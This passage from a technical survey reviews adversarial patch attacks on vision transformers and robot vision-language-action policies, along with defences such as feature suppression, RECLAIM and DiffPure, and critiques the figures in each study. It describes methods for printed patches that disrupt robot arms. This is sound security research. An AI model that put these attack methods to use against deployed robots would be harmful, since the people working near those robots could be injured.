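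The full attack fooled other transformers on 58.67% of images, averaged over four surrogates. The best of the other methods compared, most of them designed for CNNs, reached 52.28%. Against robustly trained CNNs, the full attack succeeded on 22.38% of images, barely more than the 21.53% reached by adding momentum to the ordinary attack.

Lovisotto and colleagues strengthened Attention-Fool by adding an attention term, whereas this attack transfers better when it ignores attention. The findings are compatible because the first was measured on the model being attacked and the second on other models. A white-box attacker can exploit any peculiarity of the target, including the exact directions of its queries and keys. Another transformer has learned different query and key matrices, so a change that redirects attention in the surrogate may do nothing there. The content of the tokens probably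 differs less, since all these models have to recognise the same objects. This attack also can't change any pixel by more than 16 grey levels, a limit that adversarial patches don't have, so targeting the surrogate's attention leaves less room to disrupt features that the victim may share.

Wei and colleagues give this explanation and a second one. They say that attention gradients make the grid patches of a perturbation depend on each other, and that such dependence is known to hurt transfer between CNNs. Their results give the second explanation little support, since an older method that directly reduces this dependence averaged about 27% on transformers, less than a percentage point above the unmodified attack.

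Deleting the attention term raised the attack's success rate by at least 12 points, which is puzzling if the term is so small that ordinary attacks in effect ignore it, as Lovisotto and colleagues concluded. The ratio they measured may understate the term's influence, because it is a median for single layers and a gradient passes through twelve of them. The attack also uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and a small term can flip the sign wherever the larger contributions nearly cancel. Counting how many signs change when the attention term is removed would show how much it affects the attack.

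### A patch for any position

In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) designed a patch, G-Patch, to work without being aligned with the grid. It makes a transformer return the attacker's chosen label wherever it is placed in the picture.

A small generator network of five convolutional layers turns random noise into a patch. A second component pastes the patch at a random position in a training image, and the victim model classifies the result. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to raise the probability of the chosen label. The output layer computes k·tanh(x) + k with k = 0.5, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Shao compares the set-up to a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other, but here the victim model stays fixed. The procedure is closer to the averaged search by Brown and colleagues, except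 that a network produces the patch instead of the attacker adjusting its pixels directly.

The success rates below count images that the victim classified correctly without the patch and assigned to the attacker's label with it.

| Patch size | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

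A patch that works at any position has to be larger than one aligned with the model's grid. Patch-Fool needs one grid patch, about 0.5% of the image, while G-Patch needs roughly 25 times that area to work reliably on ViT-B/16. This may be partly because an unaligned patch controls fewer whole tokens than its area suggests. A 48 × 48 patch covers nine grid patches when aligned with the grid, but only four completely when misaligned in both directions. An 80 × 80 patch always covers at least 16 completely.

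Swin was the easiest target here, although Gu and colleagues had found Swin transformers as robust as CNNs. Gu's patches covered a single grid patch of a known image, so the two tests measure different things, and a ranking from one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Swin's tokens attend only within local windows, so the large patches used here evidently don't need to capture attention across the whole image.

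Shao does not compare the generator with optimising the pixels directly over random positions. Gu and colleagues had already shown that an unaligned patch works well if the attacker optimises it for its actual position. Averaging over positions may therefore remove the alignment problem even without a generator.

A printed patch also has to survive changes in colour and brightness. Adding a constant to some of the colour channels changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Halving the range of brightness left the patch with more than 80% of its original success rate on ViT-B/16. For the physical test, Shao printed patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, placed them beside objects and photographed the scenes with a phone, indoors and outdoors. ViT-B/16 gave the attacker's label in the published photographs, including some taken at an angle and some with bent paper. No success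 rate accompanies these examples, so they show that a printed patch can work but not how often. G-Patch also did not solve the problem of attacking an unknown model. Shao attributes the poor transfer between ViT and Swin to how different their patches look.

### Realistic patches against four transformers

In *Vision Transformers* (SPIE proceedings, October 2025), Cools, Maathuis and colleagues took a method for making wearable patches that hide people from convolutional detectors and adapted it to transformers. During optimisation, the method bends the patch as creases in clothing would, rotates and rescales it, and varies its brightness. One loss term lowers the probability of the class "person". Two others keep the patch similar to a natural image and its colours smooth.

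The targets were four base-size transformers with different pre-training, each fine-tuned to decide whether a cropped photograph shows a person. The attack success rate is the share of pictures of people that the model labels "non-person".

| Pre-training | Accuracy without patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 99.40% | 40.04% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 99.40% | 66.40% |
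| DINOv3 | 94.20% | 65.17% |
| DINO, self-supervised | 95.80% | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each transformer, so these figures show that the method transfers from CNNs to transformers, although they describe the figures as evidence that patches transfer. Their only example of a patch working on a different model is one picture, on which a patch made for the ImageNet-21k model lowered the other supervised model's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28%.

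The patches are also very large, covering 30% to 60% of the picture at random positions. A blank sheet of that size would hide much of a person, but the study has no blank or random patch for comparison, which it lists as future work. Simple covering could therefore explain much of the 40% and 65% rates, though 99.97% is harder to explain that way. The figure for DINOv3 has another problem, because in the evaluation after fine-tuning that model missed 31% of people even when there was no patch. This doesn't fit the 94.20% accuracy in the table above.

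Cools and colleagues infer that pre-training on more varied data makes a model more resistant to patches. But they optimised only one patch per model, for between 3,024 and 5,328 steps, so the differences between the four results could come from the data, the optimisation or both. They printed no patches and measured all the rates on digital images.

### How robot policies turn images into movements

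A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from a camera image and a written instruction such as "pick up the can". The robot acts on each prediction and then sees the result, so a wrong prediction can affect later ones, unlike a wrong label from an image classifier. Researchers usually attack OpenVLA, a public model with seven billion parameters.

At each control step, OpenVLA passes the camera image through two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which produce a feature vector for each grid patch. A projector network converts these vectors into tokens for a language model, which combines them with the words of the instruction to predict an action made up of seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how far it rotates, and the last sets whether it opens or closes. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the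 cycle repeats until the task is finished or time runs out.

OpenVLA predicts movements by classification. It divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and chooses one, much as an image classifier chooses a label. π0, a widely used alternative to OpenVLA, instead generates a short sequence of continuous movements.

### Attacks designed for robot actions

The bins make an ordinary patch attack inefficient. If the correct bin is number 200, then under cross-entropy the attacker gains as much from moving probability to bin 201 as to bin 1. But neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in the size of the movement, so choosing bin 201 would do no harm. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces losses that take distance into account.

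The most effective, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), finds the end of the range that lies furthest from the correct movement and pulls the prediction towards it. To obtain smooth gradients, it replaces the chosen bin by an average over all of them:

ŷᵢ = Σ_b pᵢ(b) · b/256, and the attacker minimises Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ_far)²

Here pᵢ(b) is the probability the model gives to bin b for movement i, and yᵢ_far is the far end of the range on the same scale. Another loss, UPA, is used to make a patch that turns the gripper away from its intended direction. A third, TMA, is used to make a patch that forces the model to predict a particular movement. For each loss, the attacker optimises one patch over many recorded scenes while rotating and shearing the patch at random.

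Wang, Han and colleagues computed some of the patches on simulated recordings and others on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots. They tested both kinds in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long are longer and have several stages. They ran every task 50 times. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the four sets.

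| Patch | Computed on simulated recordings | Computed on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| UPA | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| UADA | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Patches made on simulated recordings didn't need the special loss, since plain cross-entropy made the robot fail nearly every task. The loss mattered for patches made on real recordings, which had to work on a model fine-tuned on other data and in scenes that look different. The damage also depends on which movement the attacker controls. Holding movement along one axis at zero with a patch made on simulated recordings caused over 99% of tasks to fail. Suppressing rotation about one axis caused only 67.6% to fail, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

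They then tried UADA on a real arm, a UR10e with a single fixed webcam, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of the trials, and the arm sometimes moved erratically, which could injure someone nearby. They do not compare this figure with the arm's failure rate without a patch. In the simulator, nearly a quarter of tasks fail without one, so the patch may have added less than 43 percentage points to the real arm's failure rate.

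### Attacking a policy the attacker has never seen

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, gave the attacker OpenVLA as a surrogate but no access to the victim. Their attack mainly tries to change the features that the vision encoder and projector pass to the language model. The reasoning is that if a victim's features are roughly a linear function A of the surrogate's, a large change in one should force a change in the other:

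‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − e

Δz is the change in the surrogate's features, Δg is the change in the victim's, and e allows for any nonlinearity. σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector. As support for the assumption, Lu and colleagues report that a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in one victim's features, and that the two models agreed almost perfectly in their best-matched directions. But the bound depends on the worst-matched direction. If A flattens even one direction completely, σ_min(A) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound therefore motivates the attack but doesn't show that it must work.

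The attack alternates between two steps. It first adds a faint perturbation, at most 2 grey levels, to the whole image to weaken the patch's effect on the features. It then improves the patch against the perturbed image. This builds on the observation that adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained models transfer better, but avoids retraining a large robot model. Two further losses increase the attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and make the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left" while differing from the actual instruction.

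The patch measures 50 × 50 pixels, 5% of the image. The target models were π0 and two versions of OpenVLA-oft. OpenVLA-oft is a variant of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe, while π0 has a different architecture and training data. "Best earlier" is the strongest patch made with the losses of Wang, Han and colleagues. All figures are success rates in the simulator, including those the paper labels "physical", which are for patches computed on real recordings.

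| Victim | No patch | Simulated recordings: best earlier | Simulated recordings: new patch | Real recordings: best earlier | Real recordings: new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all task sets | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, one model per task set | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

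The patch is highly effective against a close relative of the surrogate model but lowers π0's score by only six to nine points. Each average comes from 400 runs, so the patch's 2.5-point lead over the best earlier patch on π0 is within sampling error.

In an ablation, Lu and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time and measured the task success rate of separately fine-tuned OpenVLA-oft models under patches made from real recordings. The success rate was 61.50% under the full attack, 62.50% without the attention loss and 85.75% without the feature losses. With 400 runs, the difference made by the attention loss can't be distinguished from zero. As in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, attacking shared features makes the patches transfer to other models. Enlarging the patch to 10% of the image strengthened the attack far more than the attention loss did, reducing the success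 rate to 20.75%.

Lu and colleagues tested the patch on a real robot in three tasks, with three repetitions, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. They call this a qualitative test. It shows that transfer to a physical robot is possible, but there were too few runs to judge how reliable it is.

### Phantom robots

π0's resistance to these patches does not mean that it is robust. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, attacked it with VLA-Hijack, which suppresses the features that represent the robot's own arm. A patch that they computed on π0 itself, using only the Spatial tasks, lowered average success over all four task sets from 92% to 21% in the simulator. The difficulty for Lu and colleagues therefore lay in the distance between surrogate and victim. This matters in practice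 because many users fine-tune a public model, and an attacker can download the same one.

Wang, Xu and Li also propose an explanation for why one patch works on many tasks. They measured how closely each token's features resembled those of the robot, and found that UADA patches produced strongly robot-like features at their own location. Wang, Han and colleagues had noticed earlier that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. All tasks require the model to locate its arm, so a false arm can disrupt any of them. Consistent with this, just adding a picture of another robot arm reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%, depending on the task set.

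Lu and colleagues say their patch avoids imitating objects, and attribute this to optimising it on the model's features, attention and word meanings together. Wang, Xu and Li still found robot-like features in it. A vision encoder can represent a patch as a robot even if the patch doesn't look like one to people.

Other attackers aim for patches that people would overlook. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches, made with a diffusion model, that steer a robot towards an action the attacker chooses. The attacker can make them using the gradients of the model that controls the robot, or using only the actions that model predicts for submitted images.

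### Suppressing a feature inside the model

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) note that two simple filters, JPEG compression and blurring, gave limited protection against the attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), which computes a patch from only the first part of a robot's run. Their defence, published in October 2026, changes the model's internal representations rather than the image.

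It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is called a feature. Horiba and colleagues trained one on runs without patches, then switched a UADA patch on and off during other runs and picked the feature whose strength followed the patch most closely. A separate linear classifier, the probe, reads the average activation in an earlier layer and decides whether a patch is present. If it detects one, the defence changes every token h:

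h̃ = h − λ z d

Here z is the strength of the selected feature, d is its direction, and λ is between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests, so the defence weakens the feature without removing it.

In the simulator, the probe detected more than 81% of the frames with a patch and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the others. The defence increased task success only modestly. On π0.5, a successor of π0, success rose from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times for ten frames each, and from 46.8% to 49.2% when it appeared three times. On SmolVLA, a smaller model, the gains were 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the defence lowered success by 4.8 points when there was no patch. Each rate comes from 500 runs, so only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% clearly exceeds sampling error. Even that gain may be partly noise, because switching the defence on exactly when the patch was visible gave 29.2%, less than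 with the probe.

When the patch stayed visible throughout, the defence lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. Better detection wouldn't help, because suppressing the feature in every frame lowered the rate further, to 7.4%. The selected feature is a good indicator that a patch is present, but it evidently accounts for only part of the damage, and removing it also disturbs normal control.

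The defence worked much better against an ordinary picture of a robot gripper. Ten appearances of this picture reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, lower than the optimised patch did, and the defence raised it to 33.6%. Horiba and colleagues had to train a new probe for the picture. Their probe for UADA patches also flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, so it does not detect only attacks.

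### Using attention to find and repair the patch

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) edits the camera image instead. It needs no training and no second model. It tries local repairs and uses the robot model's own responses to choose between them.

RECLAIM first searches the vision transformer's attention map for regions that hold attention steadily over time. The gripper and the object it is reaching for also attract strong attention, so strong attention alone is not enough to identify a patch. RECLAIM therefore uses the joint positions to calculate where the arm should appear in the image and discounts attention there. It keeps up to five of the remaining regions as candidates.

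For each region it tries nine edits, including grey filling, blurring and inpainting (filling the region from its surroundings), and runs the model on every edited image. It scores an edit by

J = r + 0.3 · ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

where r is the relative drop in attention on the region, ΔH is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next action, and s is a scale set on normal images. An edit qualifies only if a different type of edit to the same region leaves a similar pattern of attention over the rest of the picture. This is meant to avoid erasing useful objects. If no edit qualifies, the image stays as it is.

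The defence runs the full search once every 20 control steps and keeps the chosen edit in between. When it ran a new search at every step instead, success under attack fell from 52.92% to 4.17%. The choice of edit is evidently unstable from one frame to the next, and a steady view matters more to a robot than the best repair for each frame.

In Zhu and colleagues' simulator tests on OpenVLA, RECLAIM raised the success rate under UADA from 0% to 52.92%, compared with 68.75% when there was no patch. PAD, an earlier defence that locates patches with an image segmentation model, reached 40.83%. With the same settings, RECLAIM raised success from 0% to 54.58% under Lu and colleagues' patch and from 8.75% to 38.33% under UPA. It helped little on another model, NORA, where success under UADA rose from 37.08% to 40.12%, compared with 61.25% without a patch.

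Both defences were tested on the Long tasks with UADA patches, which allows a rough comparison.

| Defence and model | Patch visible | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature suppression, π0.5 | 3 × 10 frames | 54.4% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Feature suppression, π0.5 | 10 × 10 frames | 54.4% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Feature suppression, π0.5 | Throughout | 54.4% | 12.4% | 9.0% |
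| RECLAIM, OpenVLA | Throughout | 50.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

The models differ, and RECLAIM's figures come from far fewer runs (60 under attack). But only RECLAIM helps against a patch that stays in view, as a printed patch normally would. A likely reason is that it removes the patch's pixels before the first layer, so neither the patch's key nor its value enters the network. Suppression leaves both in place and subtracts a single direction later.

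RECLAIM slows control and lowers the success rate when there is no attack. A control step takes 549 milliseconds on average, about twice as long as without the defence. That average includes searches that take almost six seconds each. A simulator can wait for a search to finish, but a real arm would have to stop or continue on an old decision. On the Long tasks without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of four runs out of 20. With a harmless grey square in the picture, it fell by 25 percentage points over 60 runs, so the drop seems real. Feature suppression adds very little computation and did not reduce π0.5's performance when there was no patch.

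Neither defence has been tested on a real robot or against an adaptive attack. Zhu and colleagues used patches computed in advance, without regard to the defence. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM could look for a patch that changes the robot's actions without holding the model's attention. In the ablation by Lu and colleagues, the attention loss had only a small effect, which suggests that such patches may not be hard to find.

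### Checking the camera against the joints

Wang, Xu and Li tested their defence under both conditions. It rests on the fact that a patch can change what the model sees but not what the sensors in the robot's joints measure. From the joint positions and the calibrated camera, the defence calculates which tokens should show the robot. It then compares every token's features with typical robot features and typical background features, which gives a distribution π over the image of where the model "sees" a robot. The warning score is

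D = √( Σₖ πₖ · dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance from token k to the nearest token that should show the robot. If a patch creates a phantom arm in a corner, π places weight there and D rises. The defence then finds the tokens that contribute most to D and sets their attention logits to minus infinity, so that no other token in the vision encoder can draw on them.

In the simulator, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success under UADA from 0% to 64%, close to the 68% without a patch, and did not lower average success on clean images. A real WidowX arm put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. This is the clearest hardware evidence in this group of studies because it includes all three conditions, though it covers only one task and one patch.

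For the adaptive attack, Wang, Xu and Li added D to the UADA loss, so the patch had to disrupt the robot while keeping D low. With a weak penalty on D, patches still disrupted the robot but were detected. With a strong penalty, they escaped detection but did no more harm than random noise. The test covered only one attack on one model, on the Spatial tasks, and used the kind of patch the defence was built for.

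Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker could instead leave the robot's own features intact and make the model misjudge the object it should pick up. A sticker on the arm itself might also evade the defence. Robot-like features there have a distance of zero, so they add nothing to D, and the repair step never masks the region where the robot should be.

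## DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it

Most of the defences described so far must find the attacker's changes before masking or repairing them. Purification instead runs the whole image through a generative model before classification, without first locating the changes.

The idea of purifying an image with a generative model predates diffusion models. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row, and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small range of the original. Song and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used a generator that turns a short random vector into an image. They searched for the vector whose image was closest to the input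 and classified that image instead. They tested the method on small greyscale images of digits and clothes. The closest forerunner of DiffPure is *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021), which adds random noise to drown out the smaller adversarial change, then removes the noise with a few steps of a denoising network. DiffPure instead runs the forward and reverse processes of a full diffusion model, so its network receives the current noise level at every step.

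### The algorithm

A diffusion model treats the amount of noise as a time t, which runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The defender chooses a diffusion time t* somewhere in between. Given a possibly attacked image xₐ, DiffPure first jumps straight to that time:

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z, where α = exp(−∫₀^t* β(s) ds)

Here z is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s. As t* increases, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the result contains less of the image and more noise.

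DiffPure then solves the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The score s(x, t) is the network's estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, and dw stands for fresh random noise. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative. In practice the method takes small steps of length h:

x ← x + ½ β(t) h [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(β(t) h) · z

The term in x restores the contrast lost in the first stage, the score term removes noise, and the last term adds a little new noise. When t reaches 0, an unmodified classifier labels the result.

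Nie and colleagues used h = 0.001, so purification with t* = 0.15 runs the network 150 times. On a V100 graphics processor, this took 17 seconds for one ImageNet image, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. They list the run time as one of two main limitations. The other is that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so the method can't defend against colour changes.

### How much noise it adds

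The noising formula comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). In the standard settings, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20 and pixel values lie between −1 and 1, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). *SDEdit* (2021), which edits images by adding and removing noise in the same way, gives the same range of β for the type of model that DiffPure uses on ImageNet.

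With these settings, the integral of β up to time t is 9.95t² + 0.1t. For t* = 0.15 this is 0.239, so α = 0.79. The first stage therefore reduces the image's contrast to √0.79 = 0.89 of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.21 = 0.46. An attack budget of 4/255 doubles to 8/255 = 0.031 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the first stage reduces it to 0.028. The table gives the results for two other settings that Nie and colleagues used.

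| Images and attack budget | t* | Contrast left | Standard deviation of noise | Largest adversarial change left per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ), 16/255 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.035 |

On ImageNet, the noise at each pixel is about 17 times as large as the attacker's change. But the noise is random from pixel to pixel, while the attacker coordinates the changes to push the classifier in one direction.

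### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem compares the distribution of clean images with the distribution of attacked images after both have received the same amount of noise. Call these pₜ and qₜ. Their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(pₜ‖qₜ), measures how easily an observer could tell which distribution a sample came from, and is zero only if the two are identical. Nie and colleagues prove that the divergence never increases with t. Its rate of change is

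dD/dt = −½ β(t) · E‖∇ log pₜ − ∇ log qₜ‖²

where E is an average over images from pₜ. A square can't be negative, so the divergence keeps falling until the two distributions are the same. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise "washes out" the attack.

The theorem does not say how far the divergence has fallen by t*. For a single image and its attacked copy, which differ by δ, the calculation is short. After noising, each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 − α, and the centres of the two distributions lie √α·‖δ‖ apart. This gives

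D = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α))

At t* = 0.15, the factor in front of ‖δ‖² is 1.85. One pixel value changed by 0.031 adds 0.0018 to the divergence, but if the attacker uses the full budget on all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, the divergence is about 274. An observer who knew the clean and attacked images could then tell their noisy versions apart almost without error. Reducing the divergence to 1 would require a t* of about 0.65, where the image keeps less than 12% of its contrast.

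The denoiser and the classifier aren't given the attacker's δ, so a large divergence doesn't mean that the attack will succeed. The divergence between whole distributions can also be much smaller than the divergence between one image and its perturbed copy. But even identical distributions would not guarantee correct labels. If an attacker could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the distribution of images might stay the same while every label was wrong.

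The second theorem concerns the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. It assumes that the length of the score never exceeds ½Cₛ. Then, with high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γCₛ, where γ = ½ ∫₀^t* β(s) ds

C is slightly more than √(2d), where d is the number of pixel values. Both terms after ‖δ‖ grow with t*, because more noise covers more of the original image and the denoiser must generate more of its output. Too much noise can therefore change the image's content along with the attack.

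The bound on the error is very loose. For an ImageNet image at t* = 0.15, the first two terms alone add up to about 297, which would mean a typical error of nearly 100 grey levels in each colour channel of every pixel. The proof counts the noise and the network's correction as separate errors, although the correction is meant to cancel the noise. The first term stays at ‖δ‖ however much noise is added, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where there is no purification. Only the first theorem supports adding noise, and neither theorem gives a value for t*.

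Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They settled on 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks. The best value depends heavily on the task. For a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, t* = 0.5 worked better than 0.4, giving 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 90.6% under attack. A diffusion model trained only on faces can evidently restore glasses from an image reduced to 28% of its contrast. Smiles were harder, with 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 59.1% under attack at the same setting.

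### Attacking through the purifier

An attack that ignores the purifier has little effect. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack to reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero. When they passed the same attacked images through DiffPure first, accuracy was 89.6%, about the same as for clean images.

An adaptive attack needs gradients through the purifier. Earlier work often avoided computing them by using the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, usually one that returns its input unchanged. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), the original tests of Yoon and colleagues' purifier used BPDA, even though the purifier takes at most eight steps, few enough to compute the full gradient.

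With 100 steps or more, the full gradient runs into a memory problem. Write one denoising step as x′ = x + hF(x) + noise. If a′ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image after the step, the chain rule gives the gradient before it:

a = a′ + h (∂F/∂x)ᵀ a′

The derivative ∂F/∂x depends on the image at that step and on the values inside the network. Ordinary backpropagation stores all of these for every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps.

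Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores only the final image and its gradient. The method then solves a second equation from time 0 up to t*. It reconstructs each earlier image from the later one by subtracting the step and the same random noise, computes the derivative there, and updates the gradient before moving on. Memory use stays constant, but the method requires more computation.

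The reconstruction is approximate because it evaluates F at the later image instead of the earlier one. Nie and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional, normally distributed data, for which they could work out the exact gradient, and found that the error shrank with the step size. This check can't show how errors build up over 150 steps in a large network. Later re-evaluations found that the approximation had weakened the attack.

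### The results claimed in 2022

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, averaging each gradient over 20 random purifications. They also ran standard AutoAttack and reported the lower result. The table compares DiffPure with the best model of the same architecture that was adversarially trained without extra data. WideResNets are ResNets with more channels per layer.

| Test | Rival, clean | Rival, robust | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust |
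|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 65.2% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 64.0% | 37.9% | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 68.5% | 39.3% | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 66.5% | 35.5% | 73.6% | 43.2% |

These were the claims of 2022, and stronger attacks have since brought the CIFAR-10 figure below 50%.

Nie and colleagues note that DiffPure's lead over rival defences is largest on DeiT-S, at 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 on ResNet-50. DiffPure's own robust accuracy is only 2.3 points higher with DeiT-S than with ResNet-50, which explains less than half of the difference and is within sampling error for 512 test images. The rest arises because the rival defence on DeiT-S scored lower than the one on ResNet-50. Its score of 35.5% is the figure Bai and colleagues had published, whereas Nie and colleagues retested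 the other ImageNet rivals on their own 512 images. Retesting raised those rivals' scores by between 0.7 and 2.9 points, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. The results therefore don't show that purification suits transformers better than convolutional networks.

DiffPure's clearest advantage over adversarial training was against attacks the defender had not prepared for. Nie and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using t* = 0.125. Besides an ℓ∞ attack, they used an ℓ2 attack, which limits the overall length of the change, and StAdv, which bends the image by shifting pixels slightly.

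| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each adversarially trained model does best against the attack it was trained on, but its accuracy falls below 8% against at least one of the others. DiffPure is not trained on any attack, and its accuracy is at least 55% against all three, though none of them is a patch attack.

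The comparison with earlier purifiers used BPDA with averaged gradients. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy and Yoon and colleagues' method kept 70.0%. PixelDefend kept 9%, although Song and colleagues had reported 70%. DiffPure's accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, so how an attacker computes the gradients can matter more than the differences between rival defences.

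### Purified images lie further from the originals

Nie and colleagues describe purification as recovering the clean image. Liu and Wei (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a budget of 8/255, purified them with 100 noising and 100 denoising steps, and measured their distance from the originals at each stage.

Purification left the attacked images further from the originals than they were before. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacked images were 1.08 from the originals on average. Adding noise raised the distance to about 9, and denoising reduced it only to 3.64. The typical error per value rose from about 5 grey levels before purification to about 17 after it. On ImageNet, the distance grew fivefold, from 3.5 to 17.7. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from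 0.965 to 0.796 on CIFAR-10, so the purified images also look less like the originals.

Most of this distance does not come from the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the adversarial change with random noise of the same budget, the purified images ended up 3.60 from the originals, almost the same as before. The purifier redraws fine detail whether or not the image has been attacked. Purification brought images closer to the originals only when the disturbance was much larger. With random noise of up to 128 grey levels, the distance fell from 16.1 to 9.3.

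They also tested the idea behind the first theorem, that purification works by bringing the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Purification lowered the distance, but a lower distance did not reliably go with higher robustness. In a version that skips the noising stage and only denoises, going from 20 steps to 150 raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0%, even though the distance also rose, from 0.150 to 0.201.

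### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

Nie and colleagues had already found evidence in an ablation that randomness is important. When they replaced the reverse equation with a deterministic one that adds no fresh noise, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Liu and Wei examined the effect directly by fixing the random number generator's seeds, so that the purifier drew the same noise during the attack and the test. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from ImageNet. On ImageNet they used BPDA because the full gradient was too computationally demanding.

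| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at the test | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh noise, gradients averaged over 15 draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

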